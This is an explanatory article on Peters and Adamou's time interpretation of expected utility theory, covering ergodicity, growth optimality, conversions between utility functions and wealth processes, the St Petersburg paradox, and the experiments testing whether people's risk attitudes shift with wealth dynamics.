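# Peters and Adamou's time interpretation of expected utility theory

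## Expected utility, long-run growth and the two cases already known

Expected utility theory, the standard economic model of choice under risk, holds that a person chooses the option with the highest probability-weighted average of utility. A utility function, u(x), is an increasing function that assigns a value to each level of wealth x. Economists usually treat its shape as a fact about the person, so someone whose utility function flattens out as wealth rises is said to dislike risk. In *The time interpretation of expected utility theory*, Peters and Adamou (2018) claim that a utility function can instead describe how a person's wealth changes over time. When the function matches the process by which wealth changes, maximising expected utility and maximising the long-run growth of wealth lead to the same choices. Someone who appears to dislike risk may therefore be responding to the way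 losses compound.

### Expected utility, step by step

In the copy of their paper dated September 2026 (the 2026 text), Peters and Adamou lay the theory out in five steps. A person lists everything that could happen under each available action, and then attaches to each outcome a probability and a change in wealth. The third step is to specify u(x). In the fourth, the person works out the average change in utility for each action,

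⟨Δu⟩ = Σ p(ω) u(x + Δx(ω)) − u(x),

where ω runs over the outcomes, p(ω) is the probability of each and Δx(ω) the change in wealth it brings. Angle brackets stand for an expectation value, the average over all possible outcomes, weighted by probability. The last step is to pick the action with the highest result.

A person with $100 can accept or decline one toss of a fair coin. Heads raises their wealth by 50%, to $150, and tails cuts it by 40%, to $60. If u(x) = x, accepting has an average utility of 105, against 100 for declining, so the person accepts. If u(x) = ln x, the average of ln 150 and ln 60 is 4.55, which is less than ln 100, or 4.61, so the person declines. With this logarithmic utility, the toss is worth the same to them as having $94.87 for certain, which is the square root of 150 × 60.

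The earliest version of the procedure had no third step. After Pascal and Fermat worked out the expectation value in their letters of 1654, mathematicians assumed that people should compare gambles by expected wealth alone. In 1713 Nicolas Bernoulli described a lottery that challenged this view. In its usual form, someone tosses a fair coin until it lands heads, and the prize is $1 for heads on the first toss, $2 on the second, $4 on the third and so on. Each possible length of the game adds 50 cents to the expected prize (half of $1, a quarter of $2, an eighth of $4), and the game can last any number of tosses, so the expected prize is infinite. The St. Petersburg paradox is that a person who cares only about expected wealth should pay any price for a ticket, yet hardly anyone would pay much.

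In a letter of 1728, Gabriel Cramer answered that sensible people value money by the use they can get from it, and suggested the square root of the amount as the measure. This reduces the lottery's value to about $2.91 for someone who counts only the prize. Daniel Bernoulli, Nicolas's cousin, argued in 1738 that an extra dollar is useful in inverse proportion to the dollars one already has, so du = dx/x, which gives u(x) = ln x. Peters and Gell-Mann point out in *Evaluating gambles using dynamics* (2014) that Bernoulli's arithmetic does not quite follow the five steps. Bernoulli calculated the expected gain in utility as if the ticket were free, then subtracted the utility lost in paying for it. In the 1810s, Laplace quietly replaced this with the expected net change in utility, and Peters and Adamou use Laplace's version.

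### The coin toss, repeated

Suppose now that the person with $100 keeps tossing, betting all current wealth each time. Each toss multiplies wealth by 1.5 or 0.6. Expected wealth grows by a factor of (1.5 + 0.6)/2 = 1.05 per round, so after 100 rounds it is about 131 times the starting amount.

A single player's wealth, by contrast, tends to shrink. Over a long run, about half the tosses are heads. One head and one tail together multiply wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9, so the long-run growth factor per round is √0.9, or about 0.949, a loss of roughly 5%. The median player, with 50 heads in 100 tosses, ends with 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.005, of the starting wealth. A player needs at least 56 heads to finish ahead, and the chance of that is about 14%.

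Both calculations are right, and they are consistent because a few very lucky sequences account for most of the average. More than half of expected wealth after 100 rounds comes from sequences with 71 heads or more, which occur about once in 60,000 tries. In the blog post *Ergodicity economics*, Collins simulated 10,000 players who each began with $100. After 100 tosses, mean wealth was $16,697, median wealth was $0.52, and 86% of the players had less than they started with. One player, who must have thrown exactly 71 heads, had $117 million, or 70% of all the money. Without that player, the mean would have been just under $5,000. When Collins extended the simulation to 1,000 tosses, even the mean fell to $24, although the expectation value by then is around 10²³ dollars. Ten thousand players are far too few for the sample mean to come close to the expectation value, and the number needed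 grows exponentially with the number of rounds.

So pooling winnings would make the gamble worth taking only for an enormous group. Peters considers this the central point, because a person deciding alone has no such group to share with.

### What "ergodic" means here

The time average of a quantity is its average along one path of a process as the observation time grows without limit. In this literature a quantity is ergodic if its time average equals its expectation value. Peters (2019), in *The Ergodicity Problem in Economics*, writes the condition as

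lim (T→∞) (1/T) ∫₀ᵀ f(ω(t)) dt = ∫ f(ω) P(ω) dω.

Here f is the quantity of interest and ω is the state of the system. The left side averages f over time along a single history, while the right side averages f over all states, weighted by P(ω).

Mathematicians normally use "ergodic" in a stronger sense, to describe a whole system. A system is ergodic if its states cannot be divided into two groups, each with positive probability, so that a path starting in one group never enters the other. The time average then equals the expected value for every quantity whose expected value is finite. In the 2026 text, Peters and Adamou use "ergodic" to mean only that these two averages of a quantity are equal, because that is all they use in their arguments.

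Wealth in the repeated toss fails even this narrow test, because its expectation value grows for ever and a time average has no fixed value to converge to. Wealth fails in almost any model of growth, so the interesting candidates are changes in wealth. The change in dollars per round also fails, because a player with $1,000 gains or loses ten times as much as a player with $100. The change in the logarithm of wealth passes. In every round it is ln 1.5 or ln 0.6 with equal chance, whatever the player owns, and its time average and expectation value are both about −0.053. Ergodicity economics, the research programme that Peters leads, rebuilds economic models around quantities of this kind. Peters also claims that mainstream theory assumes ergodicity without checking it, which critics dispute.

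### Growth optimality

In place of the highest expected utility, Peters and Adamou have a person look for the fastest long-run growth of wealth, a rule known as growth optimality. The person chooses between whole wealth processes, say x(t) and x*(t), and takes the one that will be ahead, given long enough, with probability as close to one as anyone cares to demand. Formally, for every ε between 0 and 1 and every alternative x*, there must be a waiting time Δt such that

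P(Δx > Δx*) > 1 − ε,

where Δx and Δx* are the changes in wealth over that time.

Declining the repeated coin toss meets this standard. After 100 rounds, someone who declines still has $100 and has about an 86% chance of being better off than if they had accepted. After 1,000 rounds, a player who accepted is ahead only if they got 558 or more heads, a chance of about 1 in 7,000. The rule ignores the size of the lead, so the $117 million doesn't affect the result, and it sets no limit on how long the wait can be.

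A single score for each process would be more convenient than this comparison of probabilities, and the natural score is dollars gained per unit of time over the long run. This score can rank two jobs, one paying $12,000 a year and the other $2,000 a month, but not two savings accounts, one paying 4% a year and the other 1% a month. The dollars each account gains per year grow without limit, so both long-run rates are infinite, although the second account is plainly better. The logarithm of each balance grows at a constant rate, about 0.039 a year for the first account and 0.119 for the second.

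The same remedy works when growth is random. The example in the 2026 text is geometric Brownian motion, the standard continuous model of compounding returns, in which dx = x(μ dt + σ dW). The constant μ is the growth rate of expected wealth, σ is the volatility and dW is a small, normally distributed random step. If μ is greater than σ²/2, wealth grows in the long run and Δx/Δt again grows without limit. Peters and Adamou therefore introduce an increasing function of wealth, v(x). Both options start from the same wealth, so the one that ends with more x also ends with more v, and dividing by the elapsed time preserves their ranking. If v is chosen well, its rate of change converges to a finite number. For geometric Brownian motion, that v is ln x, and its rate of change converges to μ − σ²/2. With μ at 5% a year and σ at 40%, expected wealth grows at 5% a year while the time-average growth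 rate is −3%.

Peters and Adamou call a function v(x) an ergodicity transformation if its rate of change is ergodic under the given wealth process. The long-run value of that rate along a single path then equals its expectation value, so a person who wants the fastest growth can maximise ⟨Δv⟩. This is the fourth step of expected utility theory with v in place of u.

### The two known pairs

Before 2018, researchers in the programme had worked this out for two kinds of wealth dynamics, the random processes by which wealth changes over time. Under additive dynamics, wealth after T rounds is the starting amount plus the sum of T independent changes, all drawn from the same distribution. Peters and Gell-Mann show that the change in dollars is ergodic in this case. The transformation is v(x) = x, and growth optimality coincides with linear utility, which describes a person indifferent to risk.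 Under multiplicative dynamics, wealth is the starting amount times a product of T independent factors. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so the transformation is v(x) = ln x and growth optimality coincides with Bernoulli's utility function.

The two pairs lead to opposite choices on the same coin toss. If the stakes stay fixed at a $50 win or a $40 loss, whatever the player's wealth, both the expected gain and the long-run average gain are $5 a round. The chance of being ahead after 100 rounds is about 86%, provided that the player can go into debt along the way, and the growth-optimal choice is to accept. If the stakes scale with wealth, the growth-optimal choice is to decline. An observer who saw only the choices might conclude that one player was bold and the other cautious, even though both were maximizing long-run growth.

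A gamble therefore has no growth-optimal answer until someone specifies how it repeats. Peters and Gell-Mann accept this and admit that their methods offer little insight into a bet that is wholly outside time. They reply that such bets are rare, because a person who loses a house on one bet cannot stake it on the next. They consider the multiplicative model usually closer than the additive one to how real wealth behaves. Additive dynamics gives a millionaire and a pauper the same chance of gaining $10,000, which is acceptable only when the stakes are small.

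Neither the logarithm nor the idea of maximising growth began with this programme. William Whitworth connected the geometric mean to gambling in 1870. In 1956 John Kelly, at Bell Labs, derived the rule that gamblers now know as the Kelly criterion: stake the fraction of wealth that makes it grow fastest in the long run. For a bet that pays b dollars per dollar staked, with probability p of winning and q = 1 − p of losing, that fraction is

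f = (bp − q)/b.

The coin toss amounts to a forced stake of 40% of wealth at b = 1.25, whereas Kelly's formula gives a stake of 10%. At 10%, heads adds 12.5% to wealth and tails takes away 10%, so wealth grows by a factor of √(1.125 × 0.9) a round, or about 0.6%. Collins found 95% of simulated players ahead after 1,000 rounds at this stake. The problem with the original offer is that the stake is too large. Peters credits both predecessors and says the programme's "modest contribution" is to frame their observations as a question of ergodicity.

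### The versions of the paper

In a 2016 article in the journal *Chaos*, Peters and Gell-Mann promised to go beyond the additive and multiplicative cases in a later publication. Peters and Adamou posted that sequel on the preprint server arXiv in January 2018 and revised it in February 2021 (the 2021 text). The paper's entry in IDEAS, a catalogue of economics research, stops at that revision and lists no journal version. The 2026 text, dated 22 September 2026, names no journal either.

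The two texts share their main result but differ in substance. In the 2021 text, Peters and Adamou write the transformation as u(x) from the start and devote a section to arguing that utility functions must be unbounded. In the 2026 text, they call it v(x), treat its equality with the person's utility function as a separate condition, and drop the section on boundedness. They also add the isoelastic family of utility functions, which includes the linear and logarithmic cases. More ambitiously, they now present growth optimality as an alternative to the axioms that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern gave for expected utility in 1944.

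## How a utility function is converted into a wealth process and back

Peters and Gell-Mann matched two utility functions to wealth processes, one at a time. Peters and Adamou give a formula that converts almost any utility function into its corresponding wealth process, and a test of whether a given wealth process has a matching utility function. The algebra is short, and most of the difficulties come from utility functions with an upper or lower bound, which Peters and Adamou handle very differently in the 2021 and 2026 texts.

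### Why transformed wealth follows Brownian motion

Over a long time divided into equal intervals, the growth rate of a transformation v(x) along one path is the average change in v per interval, divided by the interval's length. The expected rate is the average change over one interval across many imagined copies of the person, divided by the same length. By the law of large numbers, the two rates agree if successive changes behave like independent draws from one distribution. This condition holds if v has stationary, independent increments, meaning that the distribution of a change depends only on the interval's length and earlier changes carry no information about later ones.

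Mathematicians call a process of this kind a Lévy process, and it may jump. Peters and Adamou limit themselves to continuous paths, which leaves only Brownian motion with drift,

dv = α dt + β dW,

where α is the average rate of change and β the volatility. They make this restriction for convenience. In the repeated coin toss the logarithm of wealth jumps at every toss, and its two averages agree all the same.

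The long-run rate and the expected rate of v now both equal α. The paper's central result is that maximising expected utility and maximising long-run growth lead to the same choice if the person's utility function u is the same as v, apart from a change of scale or starting point. The derivation does not require u to match v, so whether it does is an empirical question about people.

Volatility does not affect the ranking, but it influences how long the higher-ranked option takes to get ahead with a given probability. Suppose one option has α = 0.05 a year and another has α = 0.03, each with β = 0.2 and independent noise. The first is growth optimal, but it takes about 540 years to be ahead with 95% probability (this calculation is in neither version of the paper).

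### From utility to wealth

Now let utility follow Brownian motion with drift, and write x(u) for the wealth that gives utility u. How does x move when u moves? Ordinary calculus would multiply each small change in u by the slope x′(u). This is not enough for a random path, because its steps are so rough that their squares add up. Suppose x = u² and u is 10. A step of 1 up or down takes wealth from 100 to 121 or 81, which average 101. Wealth has risen by 1 on average, although utility has not moved on average. Itô's lemma is the chain rule with this effect of curvature included:

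dx = (α x′(u) + ½β² x″(u)) dt + β x′(u) dW.

This leads to Theorem 4.1 in the 2026 text. For any invertible utility function whose inverse is twice differentiable, there is a class of wealth processes under which the expected gain in utility per unit of time equals the long-run growth rate along a single path. There is a whole class because α and β are free. Each pair of values gives a different option, and the same utility function ranks them all.

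Cramer's square root is the simplest new case. Its inverse is x = u², with derivatives 2√x and 2, so

dx = (2α√x + β²) dt + 2β√x dW.

The size of the random swings is 2β√x, so someone with $10,000 faces swings ten times as large as someone with $100. Under additive dynamics the two would face equal swings, and under multiplicative dynamics the richer person's would be a hundred times as large. Peters and Adamou note that this process resembles the Cox–Ingersoll–Ross model of interest rates, in which the noise also grows with the square root of the rate.

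All three cases belong to the isoelastic family, u(x) = (x^(1−η) − 1)/(1 − η), with ln x at η = 1. For the whole family the formula gives

dx = (αx^η + ½β²η x^(2η−1)) dt + βx^η dW.

Here η is the exponent that determines how fast fluctuations in wealth grow as wealth increases, whereas economists normally interpret it as a measure of risk aversion.

| η | Utility | Swings when wealth doubles | Values of u for positive wealth |
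|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | x − 1 | unchanged | above −1 |
| ½ | 2√x − 2 | × 1.41 | above −2 |
| 1 | ln x | × 2 | all numbers |
| 2 | 1 − 1/x | × 4 | below 1 |

### From wealth to utility

In the other direction, the wealth process is known and the utility function is not. Write the process as dx = a(x) dt + b(x) dW. By Itô's lemma, the noise in u is b(x)u′(x), and this must equal the constant β. So

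u′(x) = β/b(x),

which makes utility steep where the swings in wealth are small. Statisticians know this step as the Lamperti transform. Møller and Madsen (2010), in *From State Dependent Diffusion to Constant Diffusion in Stochastic Differential Equations*, recommend it because constant noise makes simulation and estimation easier.

Constant noise is only half of what the theorem needs. The drift of u has to be constant as well, and by now the shape of u is already fixed. Peters and Adamou show that the drift comes out constant only if

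a(x) = b(x)(α/β + b′(x)/2).

An ordinary process can fail this test. Suppose a person saves a salary of c a year and invests all their wealth, so that dx = (c + μx) dt + σx dW. (Neither text includes this example.) Since b = σx, u can only be the logarithm, and the condition then requires a drift proportional to x, which the salary term c rules out. With c = $30,000, μ = 5% and σ = 20%, the expected growth of ln x is 0.03 + 30,000/x a year, which is 0.63 for someone with $50,000 and 0.06 for someone with $1 million.

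The long-run rate of ln x is 0.03 whatever the salary. If someone on $60,000 holds the same investments as someone on $30,000 and starts with the same wealth, they are richer at every later date, yet both have the same long-run rate. With σ at 40%, wealth has no long-run growth. The investments alone would shrink, but the salary keeps adding to them, so wealth keeps fluctuating over the same range.

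In the 2021 text, Peters and Adamou wrote that processes with no matching utility function were "likely to be pathological", but the 2026 text omits this remark. They describe a worker without savings as facing additive dynamics and an investor as facing something closer to multiplicative dynamics, though many people both work and invest.

### When risk-seeking is growth optimal

Both texts work through one deliberately odd process:

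dx = ((α/β)e^(−x) − ½e^(−2x)) dt + e^(−x) dW.

It passes the test, and integrating β/b gives u = βe^x + C, where C is an arbitrary constant. This function gets steeper as wealth rises, so someone with this utility function would be risk-seeking under standard theory. With β = 1, someone who has $1 values a fair coin toss to win or lose a dollar as highly as a gift of 43 cents.

Under this process, such a person has a reason to gamble. Swings in wealth at $2 are only 37% as large as at $1, so people who reach high wealth, which Peters and Adamou call "sticky", tend to stay there. They argue that a person who behaves as if they love risk will get richer than a cautious one under these dynamics.

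Utility cannot fall below C, and wealth goes to minus infinity as utility approaches C. Peters and Adamou use α = 0.5, β = 1, C = 0 and a starting wealth of $1, which gives a starting utility of 2.72. The chance that a Brownian path from there ever reaches zero is e^(−2.72), or about 6.6%, and anyone on such a path would be infinitely in debt after a finite time. Peters and Adamou overlooked this in the 2021 text and treated utility as normally distributed over all numbers, including values that no level of wealth can produce. In the 2026 text they keep only the paths that stay above C.

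That repair matters most at low wealth, where a person may accept falling expected wealth even though they could stand still. Expected wealth falls whenever e^x is less than β/2α. The chance of eventually reaching the floor is exp(−2αe^x/β), which is 1/e, or 37%, at that threshold and higher below it. Anyone who accepts the process below the threshold therefore has at least a 37% chance of infinite debt. (This calculation, too, is in neither text.) Growth optimality requires near-certainty of ending up ahead, which the process provides only if the analyst discards the ruined paths. The argument is sounder at higher wealth, where the floor is far away and the risk-seeker only gives up some expected wealth for a higher α.

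### Ceilings

A ceiling on utility causes a different breakdown. With η = 2, utility is 1 − 1/x, which never reaches 1. If wealth starts at x = 1, where u = 0, and utility rises by α = 0.05 a year with no noise, then wealth after t years is x = 1/(1 − 0.05t). Wealth is 2 at t = 10, 4 at t = 15 and 20 at t = 19, and it becomes infinite at t = 20.

In the 2021 text, Peters and Adamou gave the general formula for this date, the ceiling divided by the drift. They judged an "end of time" too awkward to build into a theory and concluded that utility must be unbounded. They also said that bounded functions are not invertible, but 1 − 1/x has an inverse for every u below 1. The more exact problem is that Brownian motion will not stay below 1. Their own square-root and exponential examples break the rule that utility must be unbounded, since both have floors.

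In the 2026 text, Peters and Adamou instead say that appropriate boundary conditions can handle any bounds. In the exponential example they do this by conditioning, which means keeping only the paths that survive. Brownian motion could have taken any of the surviving paths, but as a group these paths no longer have a constant drift, because conditioning removes the ones that fell when they were near the floor.

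François-Élie and Mazzolo (2026), in *Conditioning the tanh-drift process and related diffusions on first-passage times*, state the general rule for processes with unit volatility: add to the original drift the slope of the logarithm of a function that encodes the condition. If the condition is to survive for ever, that function is the chance of doing so from the current position. Monthus and Mazzolo (2022), in *Conditioned diffusion processes with an absorbing boundary condition*, work out the result for a ceiling. Turned upside down and rescaled for volatility β, their formula says that a positive drift α above a floor at C becomes

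α coth(α(u − C)/β²).

The hyperbolic cotangent, coth, is very large near zero and close to 1 for large values. In the exponential example, the drift of 0.5 becomes 0.57 at the starting point, 2.04 when utility has fallen to 0.5, and 0.5 again far above the floor. The survivors' long-run rate is still α, but their expected rate over any finite period is higher, so the two averages agree only in the limit of infinite time.

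If α is zero or negative, the survivors' drift is β²/(u − C), which does not depend on α. *Polynomial rate of convergence to the Yaglom limit* (2019) identifies this as a Bessel-3 process, which describes the distance of a three-dimensional Brownian motion from its starting point. That distance grows roughly with the square root of time, so conditioning on survival makes the long-run rate zero whether α was −0.01 or −10.

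When utility has a ceiling, conditioning on survival does the same to the winning options. For η = 2 and a positive α, utility is certain to reach 1 eventually, so the paths that never reach it have probability zero. Mathematicians can still define these surviving paths as a limit, and Monthus and Mazzolo's formula gives them a drift of −β²/(1 − u), again without α. On these paths 1 − u, which equals 1/x, grows without limit, so wealth shrinks towards zero. Conditioning therefore cannot make the growth interpretation work for growing wealth when η is above 1, a range that economists use routinely.

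Among isoelastic functions of positive wealth, only the logarithm works without modification. Linear utility also works if people can go into debt without limit. Some functions outside the isoelastic family also work, such as x + ln x, which takes every real value. Its matching wealth process has swings that are proportional to wealth when wealth is small and nearly constant when it is large. The theorem therefore adds to the two pairs already known, but it covers fewer functions than the phrase "any invertible utility function" suggests.

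### The St Petersburg game and Menger's prizes

The argument over bounded utility is older than the paper, and it began with the St Petersburg game. Peters (2010), in *The time resolution of the St. Petersburg paradox*, assumed multiplicative dynamics and asked at what price the game makes a player's wealth grow. For wealth w and ticket price c, the growth rate per game is

g = Σ 2^(−n) ln(w − c + 2^(n−1)) − ln w,

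where n is the toss on which heads first appears. Solving g = 0 numerically gives a break-even price of $4.36 for a player with $100, and $10.94 for a millionaire. Logarithmic utility gives the same prices, for a different reason.

The formula describes long-run growth only if the price and the prizes scale with wealth, so that a player who has doubled their money to $200 next pays $8.72 for prizes that start at $2. If the price and prizes stayed fixed in dollars, the game would be additive, and a player with unlimited credit should accept any price. Peters saw this difficulty and replied that equivalent offers recur over a long enough time, so one can group them together. But this requires the player to keep returning to the same level of wealth, and a player whose wealth is growing eventually stops doing that.

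In 1934 the mathematician Karl Menger showed that larger prizes bring the paradox back. His own prizes were tied to the player's wealth. In a simpler version from Peters, the prize is e^(2^n) dollars if the first heads comes on toss n, which gives $7.39 for the first toss, then $54.60, $2,981 and $8.9 million. The logarithm of the nth prize is 2^n and its probability is 2^(−n), so each possible length of the game adds 1 to the expected logarithm, and the total is infinite. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The St. Petersburg Paradox* has a similar game with prizes of 10^(2^n). The same method works for any unbounded utility function, because one can always find prizes whose utilities are 2, 4, 8 and so on. Menger concluded that utility must be bounded.

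Peters (2011), in *Menger 1934 revisited*, answered that Menger had left out the ticket price. The worst prize is $7.39, so a player with $100 who pays $107.39 or more could be left with nothing, and the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. The growth criterion therefore rejects the game at such prices, whereas linear utility would set no limit, and Peters considers the paradox solved.

Peters is right that the limit exists and that economists were wrong to say a logarithmic player would pay any finite sum. But this hardly answers Menger's complaint. The game's score under the criterion is infinite whether the ticket costs $1 or $107.38, even though at the higher price the player has to borrow to buy it and has a 50% chance of ending up with one cent. Peters concedes that real people would be unwise to follow the criterion literally here, since it assumes endless repetition and nobody gets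 such an offer twice.

Peters and Gell-Mann's better reply is that money is finite. If the prize never exceeds $8.9 million, the score is finite and the break-even price for the player with $100 is $103.91. That is still more than the player owns, but it buys a one-in-eight chance of nearly $9 million, and many people with $100 would take it.

Varma (2013), in *Time Resolution of the St. Petersburg Paradox*, rejects both Peters's solution and the charge against Menger. Varma argues, among other things, that a single random number could replace the whole sequence of coin tosses, leaving no time to average over. As applied to the tosses within one game, this argument does not count against Peters's solution, because Peters already treats each game as instantaneous and averages over repeated games.

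A more serious obstacle is the economist Kenneth Arrow's 1970 proof, reported in *Relative Net Utility and the Saint Petersburg Paradox* (2019), that any utility function satisfying the conditions of the expected utility theorem must be bounded above and below. Correcting Menger's arithmetic does not affect this proof. Peters and Adamou can avoid it in the 2026 text because they do not start from Arrow's conditions, and their own conditions require the growth rate to converge, which rules out Menger's game. As a result, their theory cannot rank gambles of that kind, which Arrow's conditions were meant to cover.

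## Whether people's choices change when the wealth process changes

If people's utility functions match the wealth process they face, the same person should act as if the isoelastic exponent η is 0 when gains and losses add to wealth and 1 when they multiply it. Someone who applies one fixed utility function to every gamble should show the same η in both settings.

Collins notes in *Risk and loss aversion in ergodicity economics* that multiplicative gambles alone cannot distinguish between the two accounts, because logarithmic utility and growth optimality coincide there. An experimenter therefore has to observe the same people under different wealth processes. Neuroscientists led by Oliver Hulme did this in Copenhagen in 2017, mainly to study how the brain encodes utility. Peters had no part in the design, but before the results came out he wrote in the blog post *The Copenhagen experiment*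 that the experiment might show whether ergodicity economics or expected utility theory was right.

### The Copenhagen experiment

In *Ergodicity-breaking reveals time optimal decision making in humans*, Meder, Rabe and colleagues (2021) analysed the choices of 18 people, who each took part on two days and played inside a brain scanner. The researchers excluded anyone with expertise in finance, economics, mathematics or a similar field. Each subject began each day with 1,000 Danish kroner, about $155, and spent an hour watching nine abstract images change that balance. On the additive day, each image added or subtracted a fixed amount, from −428 to +428 kroner in even steps. On the multiplicative day, each image multiplied the balance by a fixed factor, from 0.447 to 2.239 in even steps on a logarithmic scale. The researchers did not tell the subjects that the days differed.

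The subjects then made 312 choices a day, about one every ten seconds. Each choice was between two gambles, and each gamble was a pair of images, each with a 50% chance of being selected. Subjects had to remember how each image changed their balance, and they did not see the outcomes. At the end of the day a computer picked ten of the chosen gambles at random and applied their outcomes to the balance. The experimenters limited each day's payout to between 0 and 2,000 kroner.

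The accounts predict different choices between gambles built from these images. On the multiplicative day, a subject with 1,000 kroner chooses between a wide gamble that leads to 2,239 or 447 and a narrow one that leads to 1,496 or 818. The wide gamble has the higher average, 1,343 against 1,157, but over many rounds wealth hardly grows with the wide gamble and grows by 10.6% a round with the narrow one. On the additive day, the wide gamble wins 428 or loses 321, for an average gain of 53.5 kroner a round, and the narrow one wins or loses 107, for an average gain of zero. A subject with linear utility takes the wide gamble on both days, and one with logarithmic utility takes the narrow gamble on both. A growth-optimal subject takes the wide gamble on the additive day and the narrow one on the multiplicative day.

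To estimate η, Meder and colleagues assumed that people choose the gamble with the higher expected utility more often, but not always:

P(left) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(⟨Δu⟩_left − ⟨Δu⟩_right))).

Here u is isoelastic and β measures how sensitive a person's choices are to the difference between the gambles. They fitted η and β for each person on each day, using a hierarchical model that uses the whole group's data to help estimate each individual's values.

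The most likely value of η was 0.15 on the additive day and 1.15 on the multiplicative day. The average rise was 1.001, with a 95% interval from 0.83 to 1.17. Meder and colleagues report in the preprint, first posted in 2019, that every subject's pair of values lay closer to (0, 1) than to the line on which the two values are equal. They also compared growth optimality with two rivals: isoelastic utility with one η for both days, and a version of prospect theory, the psychological model in which losses weigh more than gains. Growth optimality had a 0.976 probability of being the best model for more people than either rival.

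A cruder count is less favourable to the theory. Linear and logarithmic utility predicted different choices in only 25 of the 312 decisions each day. On the multiplicative day, subjects took the logarithmic option in 72% of these, as predicted. On the additive day they took it in 49%, so they showed no real preference for the growth-optimal option in the decisions that test for it most directly. The additive estimate of 0.15 therefore depends heavily on the fitted model.

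### Later experiments

In *The influence of ergodicity on risk affinity of timed and non-timed respondents* (2022), Vanhoyweghen, Verbeken and colleagues gave 81 people 80 choices between two gambles, half of the choices additive and half multiplicative, with the numbers on the screen. Apart from a few easy checks, the two gambles in each pair had the same expected value, but one was riskier. In the additive pairs, wealth grows equally fast with either gamble, so growth optimality gives no reason to prefer one. In the multiplicative pairs, wealth always grows faster with the safer gamble. About half the participants saw a running clock, which the experimenters hoped would make them rely on intuition.

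Time pressure had no visible effect on the additive choices. On the multiplicative ones, people under time pressure took the safer gamble more often than people without it (p = 7 × 10⁻⁵). Vanhoyweghen and colleagues infer that intuition favours the growth-optimal choice, and suggest that people with time to think may have been further from it because of their training in expected values. But they compared people with and without time pressure within each setting, and did not estimate whether anyone's η changed between settings. The incentives also make the result harder to interpret, because only the six highest final balances won a cash prize, which gave everyone a reason to take risks whatever their utility function.

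The Copenhagen group has since repeated its experiment on a larger scale. Skjold, Steinkamp and colleagues (2026), in *Ergodicity transformations predict human decision-making under risk*, registered their design and analysis in advance, recruited 68 people and kept 58. Peters and Hulme are co-authors, so this is not an independent replication. Participants made 160 choices in each of the two sessions, which took place on the same day, at least ten minutes apart. This time they could see their balance, every choice changed it immediately, and the payout was proportional to their final balance. The average payout was 500 kroner and the maximum 5,000.

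| | People | η, additive | η, multiplicative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth-optimal value | | 0 | 1 |
| Meder and colleagues | 18 | 0.15 | 1.15 |
| Skjold and colleagues | 58 | 0.10 (−0.08 to 0.27) | 1.06 (0.66 to 1.46) |

All 58 participants had a higher η in the multiplicative session. The hierarchical model pulls individual estimates towards the group's, so this unanimity is slightly weaker evidence than it appears. Still, the shift appeared in both halves of the session, and again when Skjold and colleagues ran the same analysis on a pilot study and on the 2017 data.

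People who were more cautious in the additive session also tended to be more cautious in the multiplicative one, with a correlation of 0.44. Growth optimality doesn't explain these stable differences between people because it assigns everyone the same η. Skjold and colleagues conclude that a full theory needs personal traits as well as wealth dynamics, though the dynamics matter far more in their data.

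### Utility of each round or of the final payout

Doctor, Wakker and Wang (2020), in *Economists' views on the ergodicity problem*, objected that the preprint by Meder and colleagues applied expected utility theory to the wrong quantity. Subjects got their money at the end, so a standard analysis would attach utility to the final payout. The model that Meder and colleagues rejected describes someone who treats each of the 312 choices as if it were the only one.

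A person with one fixed utility function for final wealth can appear to change it from round to round. Lawson (2022), in *Expected Growth Criterion*, cites Ross's 1999 result that someone can reject a single bet but accept a series of such bets without contradicting their utility function. An observer who analysed each bet separately would see two different attitudes to risk.

Meder and colleagues accept the final-wealth explanation in principle but think it cannot account for their data. Their subjects did not know how many choices they would face, what those choices would be, which ten would count or what their current balance was. Each choice also opened more than 600 possible branches, far too many to work through in a few seconds. They cite calculations by Adam Goldstein, who had proposed the explanation. In his calculations, a person with logarithmic utility who looks two additive rounds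 ahead shows an η of about 0.98 instead of 1. Looking four rounds ahead lowers η by only about 5%, whereas in the experiment η fell by 1.

This is a good answer to the idea that subjects planned ahead in detail, which Doctor and colleagues also consider unrealistic. It is a weaker answer to their complaint about the payout limits. Because of the limits, they point out, neither process was fully additive or multiplicative. They do not work out which way this would push choices, but the two example pairs give an idea. Suppose that a subject has linear utility for the final payout, and that all ten paid rounds offer the same choice:

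| Expected payout in kroner | Wide gamble | Narrow gamble |
|---|---|---|
| Multiplicative, no limits | 19,100 | 4,300 |
| Multiplicative, limits of 0 and 2,000 | 1,050 | 1,670 |
| Additive, limits of 0 and 2,000 | 1,300 | 1,000 |

With a floor and a ceiling on the balance, a subject with linear utility takes the wide gamble on the additive day and the narrow one on the multiplicative day, just as someone who maximises growth would. The ceiling makes large multiplicative wins worthless, while on the additive day the floor and the ceiling are equally far from the starting balance. Many economists would expect utility to be linear for sums that are small compared with a person's savings.

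The explanation requires subjects to have expected a ceiling, which the instructions did not mention. They might have guessed there was one, because the best possible run of ten multiplicative outcomes would have cost the laboratory more than 3 million kroner, and because the experimenters had kept the balance below 5,000 kroner for almost all of the learning phase. A ceiling of 5,000 kroner leads to the same two choices as one of 2,000.

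The 2026 experiment by Skjold and colleagues does not settle the question. They made the balance visible and every choice count, which removed much of the uncertainty about what participants thought they were playing for. But these changes also made it easier for participants to think about the final payout, and Skjold and colleagues still tested only a utility function applied round by round, which they call "a specific interpretation of expected utility theory". They also capped payouts and used discreet controls to keep balances from going too high or too low.

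### Hard gambles, probability weights and ranks

Doctor and colleagues attribute the shift to multiplicative gambles being harder to judge. People tend to underestimate exponential growth, and they are usually more cautious when they don't know the odds, which economists call ambiguity aversion. Either tendency could raise the estimated η on the multiplicative day even if people's utility functions stayed the same.

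Meder and colleagues reply that if subjects had learned the multiplicative images less well, the estimates of η for that day would have been less precise, but they were not. Skjold and colleagues checked more directly by asking participants which of two images was better for their wealth, and found no systematic difference in accuracy between the sessions. A related worry concerns the 2017 learning phase, in which Meder and colleagues threw out many image sequences to keep balances between 0 and 5,000 kroner. This removed more of the big rises on the multiplicative day and more of the big falls on the additive day. Skjold and colleagues dropped this filter, and the shift remained.

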